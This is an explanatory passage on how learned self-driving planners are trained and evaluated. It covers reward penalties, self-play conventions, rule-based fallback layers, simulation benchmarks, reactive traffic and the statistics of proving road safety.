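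Using a benchmark score as the reward doesn't solve this. Progress was closely linked to Bench2Drive's driving score, so training a planner to maximize such a score could mainly teach it to keep moving.

### How large should the penalty be?

Penalising collisions heavily can cause the opposite problem, excessive caution. Suppose a planner earns 1 point for joining a busy road and loses 100 for a collision. It should go only if it estimates the chance of a collision at below 1%. If it can't predict whether the approaching driver will slow down, it may estimate 2% for every gap and never join. With a penalty of 20 it would join, but it would also accept a collision risk of up to 5%. Predicting the other driver's behaviour better would help more than either penalty.

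Rowe and colleagues observed something similar in HUGSIM.

| DrivoR trained on | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Human recordings and simulated recoveries | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

In the extreme scenes, other vehicles try to cause a collision. The self-play planner yielded to them and often got stuck, while the planner trained on human recordings tended to drive fast and sometimes escaped. Rowe and colleagues argue that the human-trained planner scored higher because it drove less safely. Its average speed in collisions was 5.27 metres per second, compared with 1.95 for the self-play planner. A crash at the lower speed has about a seventh of the energy, but these averages don't show how often each planner crashed.

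They also describe the extreme scenes as the only ones where imitation did better, although their results show it ahead in the easy scenes too. Imitation with added recovery examples came within half a point of self-play overall, so self-play is apparently not the only way to provide experience that recordings lack.

The caution may not come from the teacher's collision penalty. On NAVSIM's second version, when the test started from ordinary positions, the self-play planner made less progress than its imitation counterpart but avoided at-fault collisions more often, in 99.4% of cases against 98.8%. The self-play version of DrivoR, a simpler planner, made more progress than its imitation counterpart but avoided collisions less often, in 90.2% of cases against 96.1%. Both self-play planners learned from the same kind of teacher, but the cautious one also chooses among 64 paths by predicting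 their benchmark scores, which may explain part of the difference.

A partial remedy is to vary the reward during training. Rowe and colleagues assigned each simulated car its own weights for collisions, comfort and other criteria, and gave the model those weights as input. One model can then drive cautiously or assertively, and each car trains among cars that drive differently. An engineer still has to choose the weights for the real car.

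### Conventions that people don't share

Self-play can also produce driving that is safe among copies of the model but doesn't work among people. Suppose two cars meet on a hill where parked vehicles leave room for only one to pass. The copies avoid a crash whether they all let the uphill car go first or all let the downhill car go first, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the rule that local drivers follow. A car that has learned the wrong rule will sometimes wait or go at the same time as a human driver.

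Cornelisse and colleagues call such conventions effective but alien. Varying the reward weights doesn't necessarily remove them, because cautious and assertive copies can still share them. In the experiments by Rowe and colleagues, pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements during self-play, so the cars could practise negotiating with each other but not with a pedestrian deciding whether to cross.

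A small amount of human data may be enough to choose between driving conventions that earn the same reward. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a model with a basic reward for reaching a goal safely and a term that favours human-like driving, based on 30 minutes of recordings. They say comparable imitation methods use 2,500 times as much data. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and the model could coordinate with human trajectories it hadn't trained on. This model had the 0.2% collision rate in the earlier comparison of simulated traffic.

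The anchor can also be another model. *SPACeR* (2025) trains cars by self-play and rewards them for movements that are likely under a large token model trained on human driving. It reports results competitive with the best imitation methods. Next-step prediction here helps score how humanlike the driving is instead of controlling the car. Rewarding likely movements may also teach the cars human habits such as tailgating, unless the safety reward outweighs them.

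*TerraZero* argues that anchors based on imitation stop self-play from exploring freely beyond recorded behaviour, and that *SPACeR* also requires maintaining a second model. How strong an anchor should be probably depends on the situation. Following local custom matters when two drivers must agree on who goes first, but it is less useful when the car has to avoid a crash that nobody in the recordings faced.

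Thirty minutes of driving may show how people take turns at a junction, but it is unlikely to show less common conventions, such as how they make room for an ambulance. The human trajectories in the test were also recordings, so the people in them couldn't hesitate or brake if the car did something they didn't expect.

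## What do hand-written rules add to a learned planner?

Engineers can also specify safe driving without retraining the learned planner, by writing rules that act on its output while the car drives. A rule can cover right of way, for example, which none of the rewards described above did.

In the earlier crossing example, Plan B puts the front bumper at 8, 14, 19 and 24 metres over four seconds, although a pedestrian is on a crossing that begins at 20 metres. Depending on how engineers arrange the rules, the car either stops for her or drives through the crossing more smoothly.

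### Replacing an unsafe plan

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) describe an early system of this kind from Toyota's self-driving division. They trained a planner by imitation on 300 hours of driving and passed each plan through a rule-based fallback layer. The layer checks whether the car can physically follow the plan and whether the plan leaves the road or breaks a rule on stop signs, red lights or right of way. It also checks for overlaps with other road users' predicted positions and for gaps that are too short.

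The car follows any plan that passes. If the plan fails, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or stop. It applies the same checks to them and executes the one closest to the learned plan $\bar\tau$:

$$\tau=\arg\min_{\tau^i}\lVert\bar\tau-\tau^i\rVert_2$$

Plan B fails because it overlaps with the pedestrian's predicted position. Suppose two alternatives pass: a gentle stop, with the car at successive positions of 8, 14, 17 and 18 metres, and a hard stop, with the car at 7, 10, 10 and 10 metres. The gentle stop is closer to Plan B, at a distance of 6.3 compared with 17.1, so the car chooses it and gives way to the pedestrian, even though the learned planner proposed to drive on.

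Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without the layer in simulation, where other road users could brake to avoid a collision.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Much slower than the human driver, and behind | 213.9 | 277.0 |

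The collision count includes coming within 5 centimetres of the road edge, so the 95% reduction partly reflects better steering. Close calls, which include time gaps of less than one second, fell by only 40%.

The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated collision rate, 150 miles of driving would produce only 0.7 collisions on average, so the road test was far too short to confirm that rate.

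### Choosing among many candidates

Some planners produce many candidate paths, and rules can choose among them. *CoSel* (2026) tests each candidate against every road user, once assuming that the car continues along the path and once assuming that it brakes to a stop. Of the candidates that pass for every road user, it executes the one closest to the planner's own choice. Many planners use a learned scorer instead of rules. *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows cases where one such scorer, DrivoR's, chose an unsafe path although the candidates included a safe one.

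*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the candidates from a single plan by VAD, the camera planner discussed earlier. An optimiser starts from eight behaviours, such as braking, following VAD's plan or moving sideways, and adjusts each one to lower a penalty. The penalty rises if the path strays from VAD's plan or comes close to other road users or a solid road boundary, and it falls as the car progresses along the route.

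A separate test then measures the smallest gap between the car's rectangle $B_k$ and the predicted rectangle $B_k^i$ of any road user $i$ over the next three seconds:

$$\text{gap}=\min_{i,k}\,d\big(B_k,B_k^i\big)\ge 0.05\ \text{metres}$$

The car follows the lowest-cost candidate that passes the test. The test is necessary because progress was the largest term in the cost in 94% of calculations while the car was moving. On one route, the test rejected the lowest-cost candidate because it would have overlapped a pedestrian's predicted rectangle by 30 centimetres, and the car took a path with 96 centimetres of clearance. Plan B would pass at first, because the car's front bumper would still be a metre short of the crossing at the end of the three-second forecast. About a second later, the forecast would reach the point where the car meets the pedestrian. The test would then reject the plan,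 and a candidate that started from braking could replace it.

Another set of rules limits the car's speed using a forward radar, which VAD doesn't have. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the complete system raised VAD's driving score from 42.3 to 55.9 and reduced collisions from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. The lower rate is still about one collision every 180 metres, though the routes are designed to be difficult. Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system on the first 36 routes to see what each contributed.

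| Version | Driving score | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 63.6 | 10 | 3.18 |
| No reward for progress | 53.1 | 2 | 0.79 |
| No clearance test | 58.3 | 17 | 5.40 |
| No radar limit or added braking rules | 61.6 | 16 | 4.98 |

The version without a reward for progress had the fewest collisions and the lowest driving score. Hu and colleagues warn that a stalled car may never reach a point where it could collide. The counts are small, but the clearance test probably helped, because the car drove almost the same distance with and without it. Some of the benefit from the radar rules may come from the extra sensor.

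### Making a plan drivable

Even a plan that leads to the right place can be hard for the controller to follow. Suppose three successive half-second steps cover 4, 6 and 4 metres. Each position may be close to the human driver's, which is all that displacement error measures, but the car would have to speed up from 8 to 12 metres per second in half a second and then slow down just as sharply.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* corrects such plans before the controller receives them. It keeps the car's recent movement and the last planned position fixed, then moves the positions in between to minimise

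$$3S+8C+0.05D$$

$S$ adds up the squared changes from one step to the next, $C$ penalises sharp turns, and $D$ is the squared distance from the original plan. If we ignore heading and how the plan joins the car's earlier movement, steps of 4, 6 and 4 metres give $S=2^2+2^2=8$. Three steps of 4.67 metres end in the same place and give $S=0$.

Plan B still enters the crossing under this method, because its last position, at 24 metres, is past the start of the crossing and the optimiser keeps it there. The paper acknowledges that the method ignores other road users and can't add a stop that the planner didn't propose.

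Even so, it raised the driving score of VaVAM, the planner built on a video model, from 18.1 to 31.0 in HUGSIM without changing the network. On a subset of 34 scenes, the score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 while the average displacement error of each plan changed by only 3 centimetres. For UniAD, the error increased by 3 centimetres and the score rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

The paper found another mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results. VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (median displacement 1.2 metres) than in runs that completed the route (2.0 metres). A car that crashes early has had less time to move away from the human path, so this doesn't show that staying close to it causes crashes.

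Much of the gain in HUGSIM came from comfort. VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its collision-avoidance score rose only from 52 to 54. Two other planners, LTF and VAD, improved overall even though their collision-avoidance scores fell. VaVAM gained 36.2 points in easy scenes but only 1.2 in hard ones and 2.7 in extreme ones.

The optimiser raised VaVAM's AlpaSim score from 11.0 to 24.5, even though AlpaSim doesn't score comfort. Replacing the simulator's default controller with a linear one, without the optimiser, raised it more, to 32.8. A planner that chooses a sensible place to go can therefore still get a low closed-loop score because of how it connects to the controller.

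### What can't the rules supply?

A rule acts only on what perception reports. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, no collision check will reject a plan for hitting her. Making a rule more sensitive also causes false alarms. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* tested different settings on recorded runs. One setting would have braked at least a second before impact in 36 of 41 front collisions, but also in 38 of 62 incident-free runs. The setting chosen in the paper would have caught 29 of the collisions and braked in 19 of the incident-free runs.

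Many of the false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb, so the team narrowed the area the rule monitored. In the first simulated test with braking, 12 at-fault collisions remained. Six involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side, which entered the narrower area too late or not at all.

The rule also needs a forecast to judge a crossing, because it has to compare where the car will be with where everyone else will be. Hu and colleagues take their forecasts from VAD, so if VAD fails to predict that a cyclist will cross, the clearance test won't detect a conflict. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) shows how much the forecasts matter. Look replaced UniAD's learned planner with sixteen textbook planners that used UniAD's own detections and forecasts. The best one raised the HUGSIM score from 32.0 to 41.8, with large gains against stationary and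 oncoming cars. When other cars steered towards the ego vehicle, which UniAD's forecasts didn't anticipate, it scored 12.9, compared with 13.9 for UniAD's planner.

Preparing for more possible futures makes it harder to find any acceptable path. Hu and colleagues normally test candidate paths against each road user's most likely movement. When they included every movement with a probability of at least 0.1, the share of cases with no acceptable path rose from 11.2% to 22.6%. When no path is acceptable, their system follows the middle of its route at its current speed, subject to the radar limit. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) reports that nuPlan's rule-based planner brakes and stays where it is if every option breaks a rule.

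A strict margin can also keep a car from merging. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second is trying to join a road where traffic moves at 15 metres per second, with a time gap of 1.2 seconds, or 18 metres, between cars. With the parameters used earlier, RSS requires 19.3 metres behind the merging car alone, so the car waits for as long as the traffic stays that dense. A human driver might signal and move in gradually while the driver behind makes room. A smaller margin would let the car merge, but somebody has to decide how small it can be. The 5-centimetre margin in Hu and colleagues' test rules out little more than predicted contact.

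### Which part made the car safe?

If a car with a fallback layer stops for the pedestrian, the learned planner may have planned to stop, or it may have proposed Plan B and been overridden. Vitelli and colleagues trained planners on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of driving, and the displacement error at four seconds fell from 2.52 to 1.18 metres. The planners trained on little data had far more collisions when they drove without the fallback layer, but with it, collisions were close to zero for all of them. The layer is therefore useful to an engineer who wants to test an immature planner, but the engineer can tell almost nothing about what the planner learned from the combined collision rate.

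nuPlan scores have the same problem. *RAD-LAD* (2026) lists results in reactive traffic for three planners in a purely learned form and in a form that also uses rules.

| Planner | Learned only | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.8 | 92.9 |
| FlowPlanner | 83.3 | 92.4 |
| PDM-Closed | – | 92.1 |

PDM-Closed, which uses only rules, does about as well as the two best combinations, so a score of 92 is weak evidence that the learned part of a combined system drives well. *Learning from Mistakes* excludes planners that rely heavily on such rules from its main comparison because their scores don't measure the learned planner alone. The rules' advantage may also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. *nuPlan-R* found that both rule-based planners and a planner combining learning with rules scored lower when the traffic reacted more realistically.

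To find out what the learned part contributes, a team could run several planners through the same scenes with and without the rules. One planner should be deliberately poor, such as one that follows the route at constant speed. The team should count failures to yield separately from steering errors. The numbers here are invented and cover 1,000 crossings where the car should yield.

| Planner | Failures without rules | Failures with rules |
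|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 900 | 30 |
| Learned, before extra training | 300 | 28 |
| Learned, after extra training | 80 | 27 |

The learned planner got better at giving way after the extra training, but only the column without rules shows this. From the column with rules alone, a reader would conclude that the training achieved almost nothing and that a planner that never yields is nearly as safe as one that usually does.

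Removing the rules can also be an unfair test of a planner that trained with them, because the car may reach speeds and positions that the planner did not encounter in training. The team could therefore also run the rules without letting them control the car, and record each time they would have intervened. Retraining the planner without the rules would show whether it had failed to learn to yield only because the rules always made the car yield first.

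Gao and colleagues ran part of this test on Lao Siji. Closed-loop training raised its score by 0.142 with all the rules active and by 0.319 when the controller received the network's plan directly, so the network itself had improved. But in the earlier test without the rule for following the car ahead, the network still didn't reliably keep a safe gap.

In GatedVLA, automatic braking similarly reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11 out of 150, although the team had tuned the braking rule on those same scenes. In the runs without this rule, the learned planner's last plan before a front collision included no braking in 64% of cases.

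## What would show that a planner is safe on the road?

Running a planner with and without its rules can show which part prevented a failure, but not how often the complete car would fail on a real road. Each kind of test answers part of that question.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop test | Whether a plan is sensible from where a human driver was | Whether the planner can recover from its own errors |
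| Pseudo-simulation | Whether the next plan is sensible from somewhere nearby | Errors that build up over many plans |
| Reconstructed street with log replay | Whether the car can drive itself for 20 to 100 seconds | Whether other people would have made room |
| Simulation with reactive traffic | How the car deals with traffic that responds | Whether real people respond in the same way |
| Public road | Actual crashes and violations | Very rare crashes, and which part of the system prevented the others |

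### A second plan from a nearby position

An ordinary open-loop test always starts where the human driver was. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind NAVSIM's second version, which also tests a plan that starts from a different position, without running a full simulation.

In the first stage, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a four-second path. A simulated car follows this path, and surrounding vehicles react according to the Intelligent Driver Model. In the second stage, the planner receives camera images from places where the car might be four seconds later, and proposes a new four-second path from each. The team renders these images before the test by fitting a 3D model to the recorded street, which takes one to two hours per scene.

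The new starting points form a grid around where the human driver ended up. They are half a metre apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road. The grid starts at the shortest distance in which the car could stop and ends at the farthest it could get. For a car at 10 metres per second, with an assumed limit of 4 m/s² for braking and accelerating, the grid runs from 12.5 to 72 metres ahead. The team then discards points that already break a rule, such as those off the road.

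The starting points closest to the end of the planner's own first path count most. With $s_1$ for the first-stage score, $s_2^i$ for the score from starting point $x_i$, and $\hat x$ for the place where the first path ended,

$$s=s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_2^i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma^2=0.1$$

Suppose the first path scores 0.95 and ends 20 centimetres from one starting point and 30 centimetres from the next. If we measure distances in metres and ignore the remaining points, these two get 56% and 44% of the weight. If the planner scores 0.9 from the first point and zero from the second because it drives off the road, its total is 0.95 × 0.56 × 0.9, or 0.48. A planner that does well only on the human driver's exact path therefore loses about half its score.

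A scene has 12 such starting points on average, so the planner runs 13 times. An eight-second simulation in nuPlan would run it 80 times.

To check the method, Cao and colleagues used it to score 83 planners (37 rule-based and 46 learned) and compared the results with nuPlan's closed-loop scores in reactive traffic. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for a single plan scored the same way. Displacement error had almost no relationship with the closed-loop score.

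A correlation of 0.89 is high, but the scatter around the fitted line is still about 46% as large as the overall spread of closed-loop scores. A high correlation was also easier to get because the planners varied so widely, from one that continues at constant speed to PDM-Closed, the strongest rule-based planner. The test can probably distinguish a good planner from a poor one, but not from another good one.

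The check also covered less than the benchmark does. The 46 learned planners were variants of two designs, PlanCNN and Urban Driver. All 83 planners received exact maps and positions, so the correlation supports the two-stage idea but doesn't test the rendered images. Both sides of the comparison used the Intelligent Driver Model for traffic, so any flaw in that traffic affected both.

A separate test measured the effect of using rendered images. LTF, a camera planner trained only on real pictures, scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions, and 44.2 on images rendered from the shifted positions. It recognised roads and vehicles about equally well in both rendered sets, so most of the drop seems to come from the planner being somewhere unfamiliar. On the public leaderboard, LTF's collision score fell from 96.2 in the first stage to 77.7 in the second, while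 the score for DrivoR, a much stronger camera planner, fell from 99.1 to 92.3.

Checking only two plans may still miss important errors. *LaWanle* tested three planners on junction turns they had already completed in simulation, but disturbed the car just as it entered the junction. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused a failure in 1 of 176 runs. When the car was rotated 4 degrees towards the more sensitive side, the planners failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Pseudo-simulation takes the heading at each new starting point from a similar human trajectory, so it may seldom test a car that points a few degrees the wrong way for its position.

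Cao and colleagues don't claim that their score predicts safety on real roads.

### Longer drives through reconstructed streets

A planner's errors can build up over dozens or hundreds of decisions in simulators of reconstructed streets, such as AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. HUGSIM has 436 scenarios of up to 100 seconds each, taken from four driving datasets. Odyssey has 100 city routes, also of up to 100 seconds each, made from nuPlan recordings in four cities.

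*LaWanle* extracted 269 ordinary right-angle turns from the three simulators. The table gives the percentage that each planner completed. A turn counted as completed even if the planner ran a red light or crossed a lane marking. The NAVSIM scores come from single plans that start on the recorded path, without the second stage described above.

| Planner | NAVSIM | AlpaSim turns | Odyssey turns | HUGSIM turns |
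|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | – | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| The team's own planner, based on openpilot | 88.7 | 75.9 | 56.4 | 46.6 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

Under a stricter rule, AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and py123d_garage produced acceptable plans in 86 to 95% of NAVSIM's own samples of turns. About half of those samples begin when the human driver is already turning, so a planner can pass by continuing the motion. Even in samples that begin before the turn, a planner can drive straight for four seconds without leaving the road and score almost as well as if it had turned.

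Planners also rank differently from one simulator to another, so an engineer who tests them in only one could easily choose the wrong planner. WA-JEPA completed the most turns in HUGSIM and almost the fewest in AlpaSim. On average, planners completed 64% of the turns in simulators where their developers had trained them or reported results, and 36% in the others.

Part of the disagreement comes from the controllers used in the tests. When the team replaced Odyssey's controller with one of the kind AlpaSim uses, their planner completed half as many turns. They also found that HUGSIM's controller had been tracking a wrongly arranged heading, and that its results could change when the computer was busy, because the calculation stopped after 0.05 seconds even if it hadn't finished.

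The rendered images are another source of uncertainty. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* points out that researchers seldom judge rendering methods on views far from the ones used to build the scene. A simulator must render such views when a car drifts 3 metres into the next lane. Odyssey's images reportedly stay clean far from the recorded path, and *LaWanle* found that rendering faults did not explain the failed turns. But a planner may still react differently to a distorted cyclist than to a real one.

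HUGSIM's total score mostly measures how a planner handles vehicles that the designers inserted, not whether it completes its turns. They added vehicles to 81% of the scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of these steers at the planner's car. The recorded human drive, which can't react to the inserted vehicles, scores 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. Failed turns account for only about a tenth of the points that planners lose. WA-JEPA and py123d_garage both score 0.46, although WA-JEPA completed 68% of the turns and py123d_garage completed 51%.

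Gao and colleagues ran openpilot through HUGSIM, where it had the best collision score (0.819) of the seven planners they compared because it often stalled, completing only 22% of the route on average. In Odyssey, a collision doesn't end the drive, so a planner can hit something and still earn points for finishing.

These drives are short compared with a real journey. AlpaSim's 433 scenes of 20 seconds total 2.4 hours, and Odyssey's routes total less than 3 hours. Many of the difficult parts also go untested. In Odyssey, each of the six released planners in the table never reached 16% to 40% of the turns. In nine out of ten failed turns, the car hit no other vehicle, so the results are mainly about steering and give little evidence of how well the planners give way.

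### Traffic that can't respond, and traffic that responds badly

AlpaSim and the Odyssey routes used here replay the recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the planner's car, so a car that correctly stops for a pedestrian may be hit from behind. The benchmark may correctly count the collision as the replayed car's fault. But if the analyst leaves the scene out, the planner gets no credit for stopping, while a planner that drove on and narrowly missed the pedestrian would keep its score.

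Simulated traffic controlled by a learned model can brake for the planner's car. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaces nuPlan's Intelligent Driver Model with SMART, the token-based traffic model described earlier. The researchers trained SMART on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios, and it updates its prediction of everyone's next movement every half second. Vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model ignore a car signalling to move in from the side, while SMART's vehicles take all nearby traffic into account.

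The table shows the results on nuPlan's standard test of 1,090 scenarios and on 280 harder ones.

| Planner | Standard, formula traffic | Standard, SMART traffic | Hard, formula traffic | Hard, SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (trained by rewards) | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| PLUTO (with rules) | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
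| Diffusion Planner | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| GameFormer (with rules) | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PlanCNN | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
| DTPP (with rules) | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| GC-PGP | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| PDM-Open | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Urban Driver | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| Recorded human drive | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

Nearly every score fell. On the standard test, planners trained purely by imitation lost an average of 5.2 points and rule-based planners lost 2. On the hard test, the imitation planners lost 2.8 points and the rule-based planners lost 4.5. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that the usual traffic makes planners look better than they are and distorts their rankings.

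The table gives only weak support for the claim about rankings. Planners' scores in the two kinds of traffic have a rank correlation of 0.99 on the standard test and 0.98 on the hard one. On the standard test, only PDM-Open and GC-PGP swapped places. A developer choosing the best planner from either column would make almost the same choice.

The drop in scores is also ambiguous. The recorded human drive lost 4 points on the standard test, and the planners lost 3.9 on average. The replayed drive can't respond to traffic that departs from the recording, so its loss doesn't indicate bad driving. Some of the planners' loss may come from SMART's mistakes, since simulated road users trained by imitation collide far more often than real ones.

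SMART is still the more realistic of the two, scoring 0.76 for realism on Waymo's challenge against 0.62 for the formula. But in nuPlan, Hagedorn and colleagues always use the most probable movement, to keep the simulation repeatable. If a model gives a 60% chance that a driver lets the car in and a 40% chance that he closes the gap, the simulated driver lets it in every time, so the planner is never tested against a driver who closes the gap.

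Rankings changed much more in a small set of lane changes in heavy traffic. PlanTF and DTPP led with 74 and 73 points when the formula controlled the traffic, but fell to 42 and 24 when SMART did. PlanCNN fell from 61 to 0. CaRL, which had trained among formula-driven cars, fell from 66 to 29, while the simple IDM planner moved from fourth place to first with 53. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.4. The individual scores mean little, because only ten scenarios had traffic this dense and some may not have allowed a safe lane change. Still, the overall pattern suggests that the choice of simulated traffic matters most where the car has to negotiate for space, which ordinary scenarios seldom require.

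### How much can a test without failures prove?

Suppose a planner completes $n$ independent scenes without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that we can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For AlpaSim's 433 scenes, the limit is 0.69%, or one failure in every 145 scenes. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, so that is one failure every 48 minutes of driving. A planner could therefore pass every scene and still fail too often to be allowed on the road.

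Lao Siji, the best planner in the earlier comparison, actually failed in about 35 of the 433 scenes, which gives an estimated failure rate of roughly 6% to 11%. However, the team had used those scenes to choose the planner's settings, and the formula assumes that the scenes weren't used that way.

Only scenes in which the car should yield can test whether the planner gives way. If 30 of the 433 scenes are of that kind and the planner yields in all of them, its true failure rate in such scenes could still be as high as 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such scenes without a failure.

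Repeating similar scenes adds little evidence that a planner is safe. *LaWanle* tested 99 turns in HUGSIM from eight slightly different starts each, which makes 792 runs. If these runs were independent, WA-JEPA's pass rate of 68% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But the turns are at only 22 places, and accounting for that widens the interval to between 51% and 83%. The results distinguished only 4 of the 21 possible pairs of planners.

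A combined score can hide a difference between planners that the underlying data might reveal. *WorkIng* (2026) compared two camera planners on 85 simulated routes through motorway roadworks. Their driving scores were 0.65 and 0.63, too close to rank the planners from a single run. One planner got further by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions.

The same rule applies to miles on the road. If an event happens $r$ times per mile, a fleet has to drive $3/r$ miles without one to show that its rate is below $r$. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to road deaths. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

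$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million or so miles without a death. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Either result would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If their true fatality rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles to be likely to show the difference. If the software changed during that time, it would be unclear how many of the earlier miles still counted.

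### What do records from real roads add?

Less severe crashes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. In a paper published in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same areas. They reported that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. This is far stronger evidence of safety than any of the simulations, because real people were responding to the cars. But the distance is still too short to establish the rate of deaths, since human drivers at the national average would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over it.

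A planner can also have a low crash rate and still fail to give way. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, so an injury count would not have revealed the fault, even though stopping for a school bus is one of a driver's clearest duties.

In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system. Drivers had reported that cars using it ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. These reports justify an investigation, but they can't show how often the system fails, because many violations go unreported and drivers prevent others by taking over.

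Tesla's and Waymo's safety records don't isolate the effect of imitation. Tesla's engineers have described a single network that turns camera images into driving commands and learns from recordings from its customers' cars. Waymo has published research on planners trained purely by imitation and on planners that combine imitation with rewards, but this research doesn't establish what runs in its taxis. Waymo has also described a separate onboard check on the paths its models propose. The two companies' systems also differ in their sensors, where they operate and whether a person supervises them, and any of these could account for a difference in safety.

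To measure how much imitation contributes to safety, a company would have to run two versions of its software in the same cars on the same streets. Suppose one version has an injury crash every million miles and the other has half as many. Each would have to drive about 23 million miles before the difference was likely to be statistically significant, and the company would have to keep the worse version on the road until then.
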